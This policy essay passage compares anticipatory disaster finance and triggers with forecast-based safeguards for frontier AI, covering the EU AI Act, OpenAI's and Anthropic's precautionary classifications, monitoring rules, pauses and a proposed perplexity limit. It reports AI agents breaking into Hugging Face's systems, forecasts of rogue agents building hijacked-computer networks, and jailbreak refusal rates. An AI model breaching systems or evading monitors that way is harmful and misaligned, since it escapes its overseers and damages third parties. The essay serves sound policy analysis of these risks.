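Authorities can then order evacuations, buy and distribute food, move response teams into place and give cash to the poorest households. Spending must be proportionate to the forecast severity, the lead time and the expected damage. If a later assessment no longer projects severe impacts, the council must recommend lifting the declaration immediately. The declaration lapses automatically when the hazard strikes. If the disaster does not come, unspent money returns to its fund or to the treasury, welfare offices store the food, and contractors receive fair payment for work already done.

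The Act leaves a lot to judgement. It defines an imminent disaster as one that is "highly probable" without giving a figure, and the president "may" declare one, whereas Estrada's bill used "shall". The bill also defined a trigger and covered epidemics, while the Act covers only weather, climate and geological hazards that scientists can forecast. A strict reading of the three-day condition would exclude flash floods and some cyclones.

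Its penalties also encourage officials to be cautious about making a declaration. Anyone who manipulates an assessment to support an improper declaration faces a fine or six to 12 years in prison. The new offence does not cover manipulating an assessment to prevent a declaration, although an older law punishes dereliction of duty that costs lives. Congress also left out a clause in Estrada's bill that committed the government to a "no regrets" approach when a forecast disaster does not happen. Officials who use their new powers therefore have little new protection from blame for a false alarm.

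The law has not yet had a clear test. Officials had finished drafting the detailed rules by late October 2025, according to the Manila Bulletin's *OCD finalizes IRR of Imminent Disaster Act* (2025). Less than two weeks later, after one typhoon and with Fung-Wong approaching, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. declared a national calamity, the older status, to cover both storms, according to Cebu Daily News' *Marcos OKs national calamity due to Tino, looming super typhoon*. Damage from the first storm had already made that status available.

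### Money agreed beforehand

A legal power to spend is of little use without money. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, which paid for most of the early cash in Bangladesh, collects donations before anyone knows where disasters will happen. For anticipatory action, the UN's humanitarian chief approves a plan, a trigger and a sum in advance, so agencies don't have to write a proposal when a flood is already approaching.

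The Red Cross has a similar fund. It allocated 216,399 Swiss francs to the Philippine typhoon plan in September 2024, according to the international Red Cross federation's *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (IFRC, 2026). When Typhoon Fung-Wong activated the plan 14 months later, nobody had to look for the money. The activation was very small for a storm of that size, with a budget of 20,725 francs. It helped 880 people, partly by strengthening their houses.

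It is easier to show that early aid arrives quickly than that it helps people. Tiu Laurel and Dabbadie, the Philippine agriculture secretary and the local head of the UN's food and agriculture agency, write that in November 2024 money and technical support were released within minutes of the trigger, up to 72 hours before landfall. About 6,400 farmers and fishers in two provinces received 3,300 pesos (about $56) each before the markets closed, and co-operatives moved 283 boats to safety. Both men help run the scheme, and they do not compare recipients with similar families who received nothing.

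The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how money agreed beforehand can still arrive late. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of bonds and $105 million of related contracts to private investors. Investors received high interest, funded by Germany and Japan. If an outbreak met the conditions, they would lose some or all of their money, and the bank would pass it to poor countries. The conditions included minimum numbers of deaths and affected countries, a growth rate for cases, and a wait of at least 12 weeks after the designated start of the outbreak.

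The bonds paid nothing during the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, although more than 2,000 people died. The terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and the disease barely crossed the border. The scheme's only payments for that epidemic came from a separate pot of donated money.

COVID-19 did not meet the conditions until 17 April 2020, nearly four months after doctors identified the outbreak and after the world had passed two million confirmed cases. The payout was about $196 million, the most the terms allowed for a coronavirus. The World Bank divided it among more than 60 countries, about $3 million each on average. An official could decide whether to release money from the UN's emergency fund, and it had released $15 million for COVID-19 on 1 March, almost seven weeks before the bonds' conditions were met. The World Bank later dropped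 its plan for a second set of bonds.

The long wait and the death counts met investors' demand for conditions that they could price and that no government could easily manipulate. But deaths come late in an epidemic, and money for containment is most useful while deaths are few. The trigger was automatic but slow because it measured harm that had already happened. An AI scheme that paid out only after a confirmed number of AI-assisted attacks would have the same fault, and the difficulty of proving that an attacker had used AI would make it worse.

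### Duties to look ahead in EU law

The EU's AI Act has a rule that can take effect before a threshold is crossed. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after this condition is met "or it becomes known that it will be met".

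This forecast is unusually easy because the developer controls the quantity it is forecasting. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second and reach the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The developer can do this calculation before training starts. If it settles its plan on the day training starts, it has to notify the Commission by day 14, about two weeks before the model crosses the threshold.

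A developer can keep training its model after notifying the Commission. The Commission adds the model to a public list, and the developer has a continuing duty to evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties apply to a class of large models, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. Early notice mainly gives the Commission time to prepare. The amount of computing is only a rough proxy for danger.

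Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers that sign the safety chapter define tiers of systemic risk and estimate when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution and may draw on outside forecasts and surveys, but they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

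Under the Code, signatories estimate when their models will reach the next tier, which is close to what an anticipatory plan needs. They also have to describe the safeguards they would need once a model reaches each tier, which is an if-then commitment. But if a developer's estimate moves from three years to six months, the Code doesn't require new spending or set a new deadline. The EU could add such a requirement without asking for a new kind of forecast. For instance, developers could agree to begin building a tier's safeguards when they put the chance of reaching it within a year at 20 per cent or more.

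Signing the Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined. Each estimate covers only the signatory's own models, so a hospital worried about another developer's open-weight model would learn little from it.

### Britain's plans in late 2026

British officials have recently received strong warnings but have had no agreed response to them. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read a committee of MPs the conclusion of a letter from AISI. AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

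Earlier that month, the National Cyber Security Centre had said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). As reported, neither warning gave a probability and only the second had a time limit, so a minister could accept both and still not know whether to spend money this month.

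Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. It would be built on human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage risk, and public benefit. AISI is to propose technical standards. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit.

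The domestic measures are also mostly intentions. In a speech reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to look at stronger protections through a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, and at ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

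Her criticism is fair, but some useful work had already begun. Two pilot schemes had used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that Narayan also advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disabled their first. Neither of these no-regret actions needs a trigger.

More burdensome measures need a trigger set in advance. The London think tank Chatham House recommends giving governments contingency powers that take effect automatically when predefined conditions are met. These powers would let governments demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a system's operation and open international channels. Courts would limit the use of these powers, and governments would have to be open about how they used them.

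Chatham House designed these powers for a crisis that has already begun. A court would probably want stronger grounds before letting a government restrict a company based on a forecast. A government could therefore use forecasts to trigger the mildest power, demanding data, and restrict companies only once it observes danger.

Chatham House also suggests drafting agreements before anyone needs them. American officials had a full draft of an international amendment on refrigerant gases years before countries were willing to sign it in 2016. A draft AI law with an agreed trigger would save time in the same way, though a parliament would still have to debate it.

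### Who should make the forecast

AI developers know the most about their next models, but they would also pay for many of the measures that a high forecast would trigger. This gives them a reason to report a forecast just below the threshold for action, such as 19 per cent when they have to act at 20.

Scoring the forecasts afterwards would not remove this incentive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer must spend 40 million on safeguards if its own forecast reaches 20 per cent, and it privately believes the chance is 30 per cent. With the Brier score, reporting q when you believe p worsens your expected score by (q − p)², so reporting 19 per cent worsens the developer's by 0.11², or 0.0121 points. A regulator would have to charge more than 3.3 billion a point for the expected penalty to exceed the cost of the safeguards. Proper scores encourage honesty in forecasters who have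 no stake in the result, but they are weak protection against misreporting by a forecaster who must pay if its forecast is high.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives a broader reason to expect resistance. Society as a whole benefits from being ready for an AI emergency, but the burden falls on the companies that slow down or pay for standby capacity, so each company would rather leave it to others. Companies also gain from staying vague, because a written trigger reveals what they would trade away and limits their managers' freedom when competing.

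Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which a group of players must pay enough in total to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know where the threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among those who want to co-operate, because each expects less from the others. AI companies are in a similar position if they disagree about which level of capability is dangerous and don't know what their rivals would do if they reached it.

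Mengesha's remedy is a public registry. An independent panel with changing members would choose scenarios, and a public authority would publish them. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public contracts, and they could post bonds that they would lose if they didn't act when their own conditions were met.

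With the registry, a hospital could discover, for example, that its recovery plan relies on a cloud company that intends to shut down in the same emergency. But the penalty applies only to conditions a company sets for itself, so a cautious lawyer would write conditions that are almost never met. The authority would have to judge these conditions as well as the plans. Mengesha claims only that such a scheme could improve on the present lack of co-ordination.

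Government forecasters are not neutral either. A safety institute may gain money and standing when the danger looks large, and a minister with an election ahead may prefer a low figure. It would be better to divide the work. Developers would supply data and face penalties for hiding it. Several outside forecasters, who neither pay for the measures nor profit from them, would each give a probability, and an official named in advance would apply the trigger. Information can stall between agencies, as it did in Valencia, so the rules should also set a deadline for each step.

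Outside forecasters would need much better access than they have now. Chatham House notes that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can affect whether it comes true. An AI developer may slow down after reading that its next model will probably be dangerous, or speed up after reading that a rival is close to a breakthrough.

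In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for a published forecast's effect on the outcome. Suppose a developer has a 60 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model this year if nobody publishes a forecast, and every ten percentage points in the published forecast lower that chance by four points, because customers and regulators become wary. If the forecaster publishes q, the true chance is 0.6 − 0.4q. Publishing 60 per cent would lower it to 36 per cent and make the forecast wrong. The forecast matches the true chance when q = 0.6 − 0.4q, which gives q = 0.6/1.4, or about 43 per cent.

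Simon's solution works when people respond gradually, but a trigger makes them respond all at once. Suppose an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening if nobody acts, but a published forecast of 50 per cent or more starts a review that cuts the chance to 30 per cent. No published forecast can then be correct, because any forecast of 50 per cent or more lowers the chance to 30 per cent, and any lower forecast leaves it at 60.

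Forecasters can avoid this problem by making two conditional forecasts, 60 per cent if nobody intervenes and 30 per cent with a review. The trigger should use the first, as Reichstein and colleagues advised for air pollution. The second is also useful, because the difference between the two is the review's expected effect.

Forecasts can also make a danger arrive sooner. A developer that expects a rule to bind it once a threshold is officially near has a reason to release its model early. Mengesha points to a clause in Anthropic's proposals under which a developer could lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without those safeguards. Under such a clause, a forecast that a careless rival is about to cross the threshold may weaken everyone's precautions. Keeping the forecast secret would reduce this effect, but it would also keep hospitals and the public from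 preparing. A regulator could publish the probability for the whole industry and keep the figures for individual companies confidential.

### Drills, expiry dates and standing down

An untested plan may fail for trivial reasons, such as an outdated phone number or a bank closed on Sundays. Tiu Laurel and Dabbadie report that, after years of simulation exercises, local governments and co-operatives in the Philippine province of Catanduanes now start their early-action plans largely on their own. Mengesha would use drill results to revise the registry's scenarios.

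An AI drill could begin with an invented forecast sent on a Friday evening. The organisers would time how long it takes to reach the official, release a small real payment and get the first contractor started. They should also sometimes send a forecast that falls just below the trigger or contains an obvious error, to see whether staff refrain from acting on it.

Triggers should also expire. The Red Cross approved its Philippine typhoon plan for five years, which is reasonable because wind speed remains a usable measure over that time. AI tests often saturate within two years, so an AI trigger tied to one test should last a year at most unless someone renews it. If the trigger simply lapses, a distracted government can lose the protection by accident. It is safer to keep the old trigger in force for a few months past its expiry date while an independent body proposes a replacement.

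Each action needs a rule for when it ends. The Philippine declaration ends when the hazard strikes, because ordinary disaster powers then take over. An open-weight model stays available, so for AI the action should end when the work is finished, when the forecast falls far enough, or when a fixed period runs out without renewal.

How far the forecast must fall before a programme should stop depends on what the money already spent has bought. The invented health ministry's patching programme costs 40 million, saves an expected 200 million if the threshold is crossed, and starts when the forecast probability of that reaches 20 per cent. Suppose the ministry has spent 25 million when the forecast drops to 12 per cent. If the programme protects nobody until it is complete, spending the remaining 15 million still secures the full 200 million in expected savings. Finishing is therefore worthwhile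 at any probability above 15/200, or 7.5 per cent, so the ministry should continue.

The answer changes if each hospital becomes safer as soon as it is patched. When 60 per cent of the work is done, the remaining 16 million buys only the remaining 80 million of protection, so the probability needed to justify continuing is still 20 per cent. At 12 per cent, the ministry should stop and keep the protection already in place.

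Restrictions on companies need a gap between the forecast level that starts them and the level that ends them. If a regulator imposed a restriction at 20 per cent and lifted it at 19, small revisions in the forecast could switch it on and off every month. Abaluck's proposal avoids this by requiring the risk of resuming to stay low for a fixed period. The regulator should also set a date on which the restriction ends unless a court or parliament renews it, because an agency that has imposed an emergency measure may be slow to declare the emergency over.

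## What developers and governments have done ahead of AI thresholds

Since early 2025, AI developers and governments have several times acted before they were sure that a model was dangerous. None of them had a complete plan like those for floods, but some of their decisions contained parts of one. Five questions help to compare them:

- Did anyone write down a forecast?
- Did anyone state a trigger?
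- Had they agreed on the action beforehand?
- How much time did they gain by acting early?
- Was there a rule for ending the action?

### Doubt about a present model and doubt about a future one

A developer may not know whether a model it has finished training is above a capability threshold. The tests may be too easy, or nobody may have run the expensive experiment that would settle the question. If the developer applies the stronger safeguards anyway, it has made a precautionary classification, which responds to uncertainty about what an existing model can do today.

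A developer acts on a forecast when it starts work because a future model will probably cross a capability threshold. Companies tend to describe both this and other early action as proactive, but the amount of time they gain differs.

Suppose a developer needs six months to build its safeguards and finishes a model on 1 July. If it has built no safeguards and decides that day to treat the model as dangerous, it must delay release until the following January. If it started building them six months earlier because of a forecast, it can release the model in July with the safeguards switched on. A forecast therefore helps a developer decide when to build safeguards, and a precautionary classification helps it decide when to use them.

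A mistaken forecast can also take longer to correct than a mistaken classification. A developer that classified a model too cautiously can run more tests on it, but one that forecast a capability too early may have to wait a year or more to find out that it was wrong.

### OpenAI on biological weapons

In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in a safety report on a research tool that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats and would probably reach that point soon. In June, it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach "High", the level at which a model could help people with basic training to create biological or chemical threats.

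OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). The company did not give a probability or date.

By then, OpenAI had already started on the safeguards. It was training models to withhold detailed laboratory instructions from the general public, and automatic monitors blocked suspicious answers and passed some cases to human reviewers. It had deployed early versions of these measures on o3, where failures mattered less because the model was weaker and still below the threshold, and used the experience to fix problems in the human review.

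The practice was useful because the safeguards have to be very reliable. Dataconomy quotes Heidecke as saying that 99 per cent reliability, or even one failure in 100,000, would not be good enough. A developer is unlikely to reach that standard in the few weeks between testing a finished model and releasing it.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High capability in biology. The classification was precautionary, since OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI could apply the safeguards at once because it had built them in advance, based on a forecast. By then it had about three months of practice with them, counting from the release of o3 in April.

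The forecast about "upcoming models" was too vague to score, because it would have been right whether the first High model arrived in a month or in two years. Whether ChatGPT agent crossed the threshold is also uncertain. Models of that period gave novices no measurable help in Active Site's laboratory trial. The trial did not test OpenAI's definition, but its result makes a false alarm quite possible. A false alarm would have done fairly little harm. The main harm would have been that some legitimate biologists got less detailed answers, which OpenAI could undo.

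### OpenAI on cyberattacks

OpenAI also acted, at first, on a forecast about cyberattacks. In December 2025, it reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that its models' score on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. At that rate they would have solved every challenge by early January. The company said it would plan and test as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can either attack well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

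This rule avoids one of the hardest parts of forecasting, which is predicting the month in which a model will cross the threshold. But the developer has to do extra preparation for every model, including those that turn out to be harmless. That is reasonable when scores are rising quickly and the preparation for one model is also useful for the next.

The table shows how OpenAI's position changed over the following nine months.

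| Date | What OpenAI believed | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Coming models could reach High | Planned and tested each new model on that assumption |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex might be High | Treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, then in development, might be Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
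| 1 September 2026 | Astra was Critical | Kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers when it released the model |

The February decision, eight weeks after the December forecast, was another precautionary classification. In August OpenAI faced a harder case, involving the Critical level. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release, because it could do damage from inside the company.

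OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. Moving faster than most public bodies could have, OpenAI isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring everything it did as an agent.

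OpenAI presented this as the same principle it had followed in biology in June 2025. But in June 2025 it was preparing for a High model it had not yet identified, whereas by August 2026 its tests had already found worrying abilities in a model it was developing. Many of the secure environments were not ready, and on 18 August OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused until it could move them. Karnofsky's proposed buffer was meant to prevent this kind of delay. OpenAI had treated a model as High in February, so it could have used the six months before August to prepare for the next level.

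The delay grew longer because OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Because of the break-in and the evidence about Astra, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence about how the models behaved. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August, after the company had put new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI had therefore told the public roughly what would end the pause, but not how much evidence would be enough.

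OpenAI wrote a much more exact rule for its monitoring. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule responds to observed behaviour, but a developer could write one in the same form for forecasts. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

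By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Because of the precaution OpenAI took on 7 August, stricter rules had been in force for 25 days before the company was sure. OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent of requests in tests that used tricks to get round its safety rules. Astra refused 91.5 per cent, leaving other safeguards to catch the rest.

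Later in September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release Astra's successor because the new model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI was responding to test results from a finished model rather than a forecast.

### What "cannot rule out" means as a trigger

Developers have used the phrase "cannot rule out" for several of these decisions. The advantage of this standard is that tests must show a model is safe. If the trigger were definite proof of danger, a developer could avoid it by running weak tests.

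But saying that a danger cannot be ruled out does not specify how likely it is. One official might say this when she thinks the danger is 2 per cent likely, and another when he thinks it is 60 per cent likely. Read literally, the condition is nearly always met, as with the British weather matrix whose lowest category had no minimum. In practice, the company's staff decide how much doubt is enough, and outsiders cannot check whether they apply the same standard to a model the company badly wants to release.

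A developer could keep the advantage and remove most of the vagueness by publishing the probability that triggers its safeguards. It might apply them whenever its assessors see at least a 10 per cent chance that a model is above the threshold. Assessors could then compare their estimates with the results of later, better tests of the same model. This would build a forecasting record faster than waiting for new thresholds, because each model would provide at least one result.

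### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic has also combined a forecast with a precaution. Its policy sets out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-3 applies to models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. Three months later, it applied them to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model was above the threshold, because it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous answers in real time and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic called the step provisional, which left it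 free to relax the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

On paper, this case has most of what an anticipatory plan needs, because Anthropic had written down a forecast, defined the threshold, described the safeguards in advance and provided a way to end them. The plan's weakness was that Anthropic could change the terms. Shortly before the launch, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who steals the weights. Such a change may be sensible, but other people cannot rely on a standard that the company can lower just before it has to meet it.

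### Claude Mythos Preview and the time it bought defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations that maintain widely used software, and promised up to $100 million in free use, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

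The decision was based on an observed capability, since the model had already found the flaws. However, the plan for using the time depended on a forecast that other developers would soon have equally capable models. In June, Anthropic estimated that this would take six to 12 months and warned that those models might lack adequate safeguards, according to EM360Tech.

Parts of that forecast came true early. About three months later, OpenAI began releasing Astra, which it rated Critical, with strong restrictions. By then, the weaker Kimi K3 had completed AISI's attack range. Defenders therefore probably had between a few months and a year, depending on which kind of attacker they feared. A large software company can fix many flaws in that time, but the hospitals that use its software still have to install the fixes, and most of those hospitals had no access to the model.

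Anthropic's policy had not required the restriction, and the company said it had limited the release for other reasons. The best-known case of a developer holding back a model therefore did not come from an if-then commitment. Anthropic announced the limit without setting a date or condition for lifting it.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for dangerous capabilities, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contains this promise. The company would now consider delaying a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the promise, it publishes safety roadmaps with goals for its own work and regular risk reports on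 its models.

Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones may set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.
- Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, so they make a poor basis for a rule that stops a company's work.
- One company cannot provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, without help from governments.

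Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to keep promises that bound only his company while its competitors raced ahead. Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, also defended the change.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told the magazine that he understood the reasons for the change but thought it showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the technology. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and no single moment would prompt alarm.

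The earlier arithmetic on pauses showed that a pause can do more harm than good if it hands the lead to careless developers. But the new condition is much harder to check than the old one, because nobody has defined a "significant lead" and a company under commercial pressure can usually persuade itself that a rival is close behind. Koh and Sanguanmoo's point about regulators who abandon an announced pause suggests that such a retreat was predictable.

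In June 2026, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process of AI systems designing, building and training their own successors without people directing each step. The company said this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", according to Fortune (2026). It supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

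Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not regard Anthropic's warning as a genuine call to slow down. The article, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, notes that Anthropic gave few details of how a pause would work. The company has nothing definite to do, because its forecast has no date and a pause would need the agreement of competitors in other countries.

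### Amodei's proposals for slowing down

Three months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He also forecast that within six to 12 months badly behaved AI agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

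On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic will wait longer if its security and its models' behaviour have not improved enough by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

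Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The next model does not exist yet, so Anthropic is acting on a forecast, and this is the clearest example so far of a developer doing so.

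The six-week delay is small compared with the pace of progress. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. Amodei considers the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It would help a safety team that needs six more weeks, but would make little difference to a hospital system that needs nine months.

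Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, but it may use it for safety and security work once it has checked that this is safe. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

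Unlike most of the measures here, the waiting period needs no forecast. It starts when training ends and lasts a fixed time, so an outside evaluator could check it easily. How much it slows development depends on how long each model generation takes. If a developer builds a new generation every 180 days and relies entirely on its latest model, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 8 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by a third to a half. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model. Only a wait as long as the whole cycle would cancel the doubling in pace that METR estimated at Anthropic.

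The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation:

- Developers would assess the risks before they start training a major new model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models and audit the companies, and authorities could block an unacceptably dangerous model.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees.
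- Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Authorities could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities.

The last principle would turn if-then commitments into law. It would also address Anthropic's objection to stopping alone, because the rule would bind its American competitors too. It still depends on measuring a capability, but the first principle would at least make developers look ahead before training.

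Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the proposals but doubts that they are strong enough. The main companies already test their models, and a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a California AI law and kept a separate policy for its own use. He adds that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

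American AI legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may try to pass a bill, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, may resist.

### A proposed limit on training

A week before Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger based on a measurement taken during training. Developers would agree on a limit and not train models beyond it until they could monitor AI behaviour better.

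The measurement is log-perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the log-perplexity is

ℓ = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Lower values of ℓ mean better predictions, and e^(−ℓ) is the model's typical probability (a geometric mean) for the correct token. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation set and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37 and 40 per cent. OpenAI found major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50 per cent, and thinks AI-driven research could produce a rush of improvements as soon as 2027.

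He admits that he does not know what the new abilities will be, and points out that nobody could easily have predicted the earlier ones from the scores. A developer can therefore use the number as a warning that something important may be about to change, but a hospital or a biologist cannot use it to work out what to prepare for. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but preferred it to the amount of computing, which EU law uses. The employee's reason was that developers are getting more out of the same computing.

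Companies could not yet compare their scores fairly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, and each model's log probabilities add up to −750. A model that splits the file into 1,000 tokens scores 0.75, while one that splits it into 1,100 scores 0.68 and appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference. The companies would also need a common test text, since OpenAI calculates its scores on its own internal code.

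As Exame notes, a developer can also make a model more capable after pretraining without changing this score. This is one reason Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements. He forecasts that new abilities will appear in the range of 0.68 to 0.70, but he has not proposed a number for the limit, and no other company has agreed to one. Unlike most of the decisions actually taken, his proposal includes a rule for ending the restriction. Developers could go past the limit once they had reached a stated goal, such as a replacement for today's methods of monitoring a model's reasoning.

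### The Five Eyes warning

Governments have talked about future AI capabilities more than they have acted on them. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected the most advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

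The Five Eyes group urged business leaders to make cyber resilience a priority or risk "growing operational and strategic disadvantage", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*. The group also wrote that AI "is already here", lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use.

The statement therefore combined a forecast with an observation, and readers understood it differently. Infosecurity Magazine described a transformation of cyber capabilities within months. CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to spread widely within the year, despite developers' attempts to restrict them. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), cited AI's existing ability to find and exploit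 flaws at great speed and scale as its reason.

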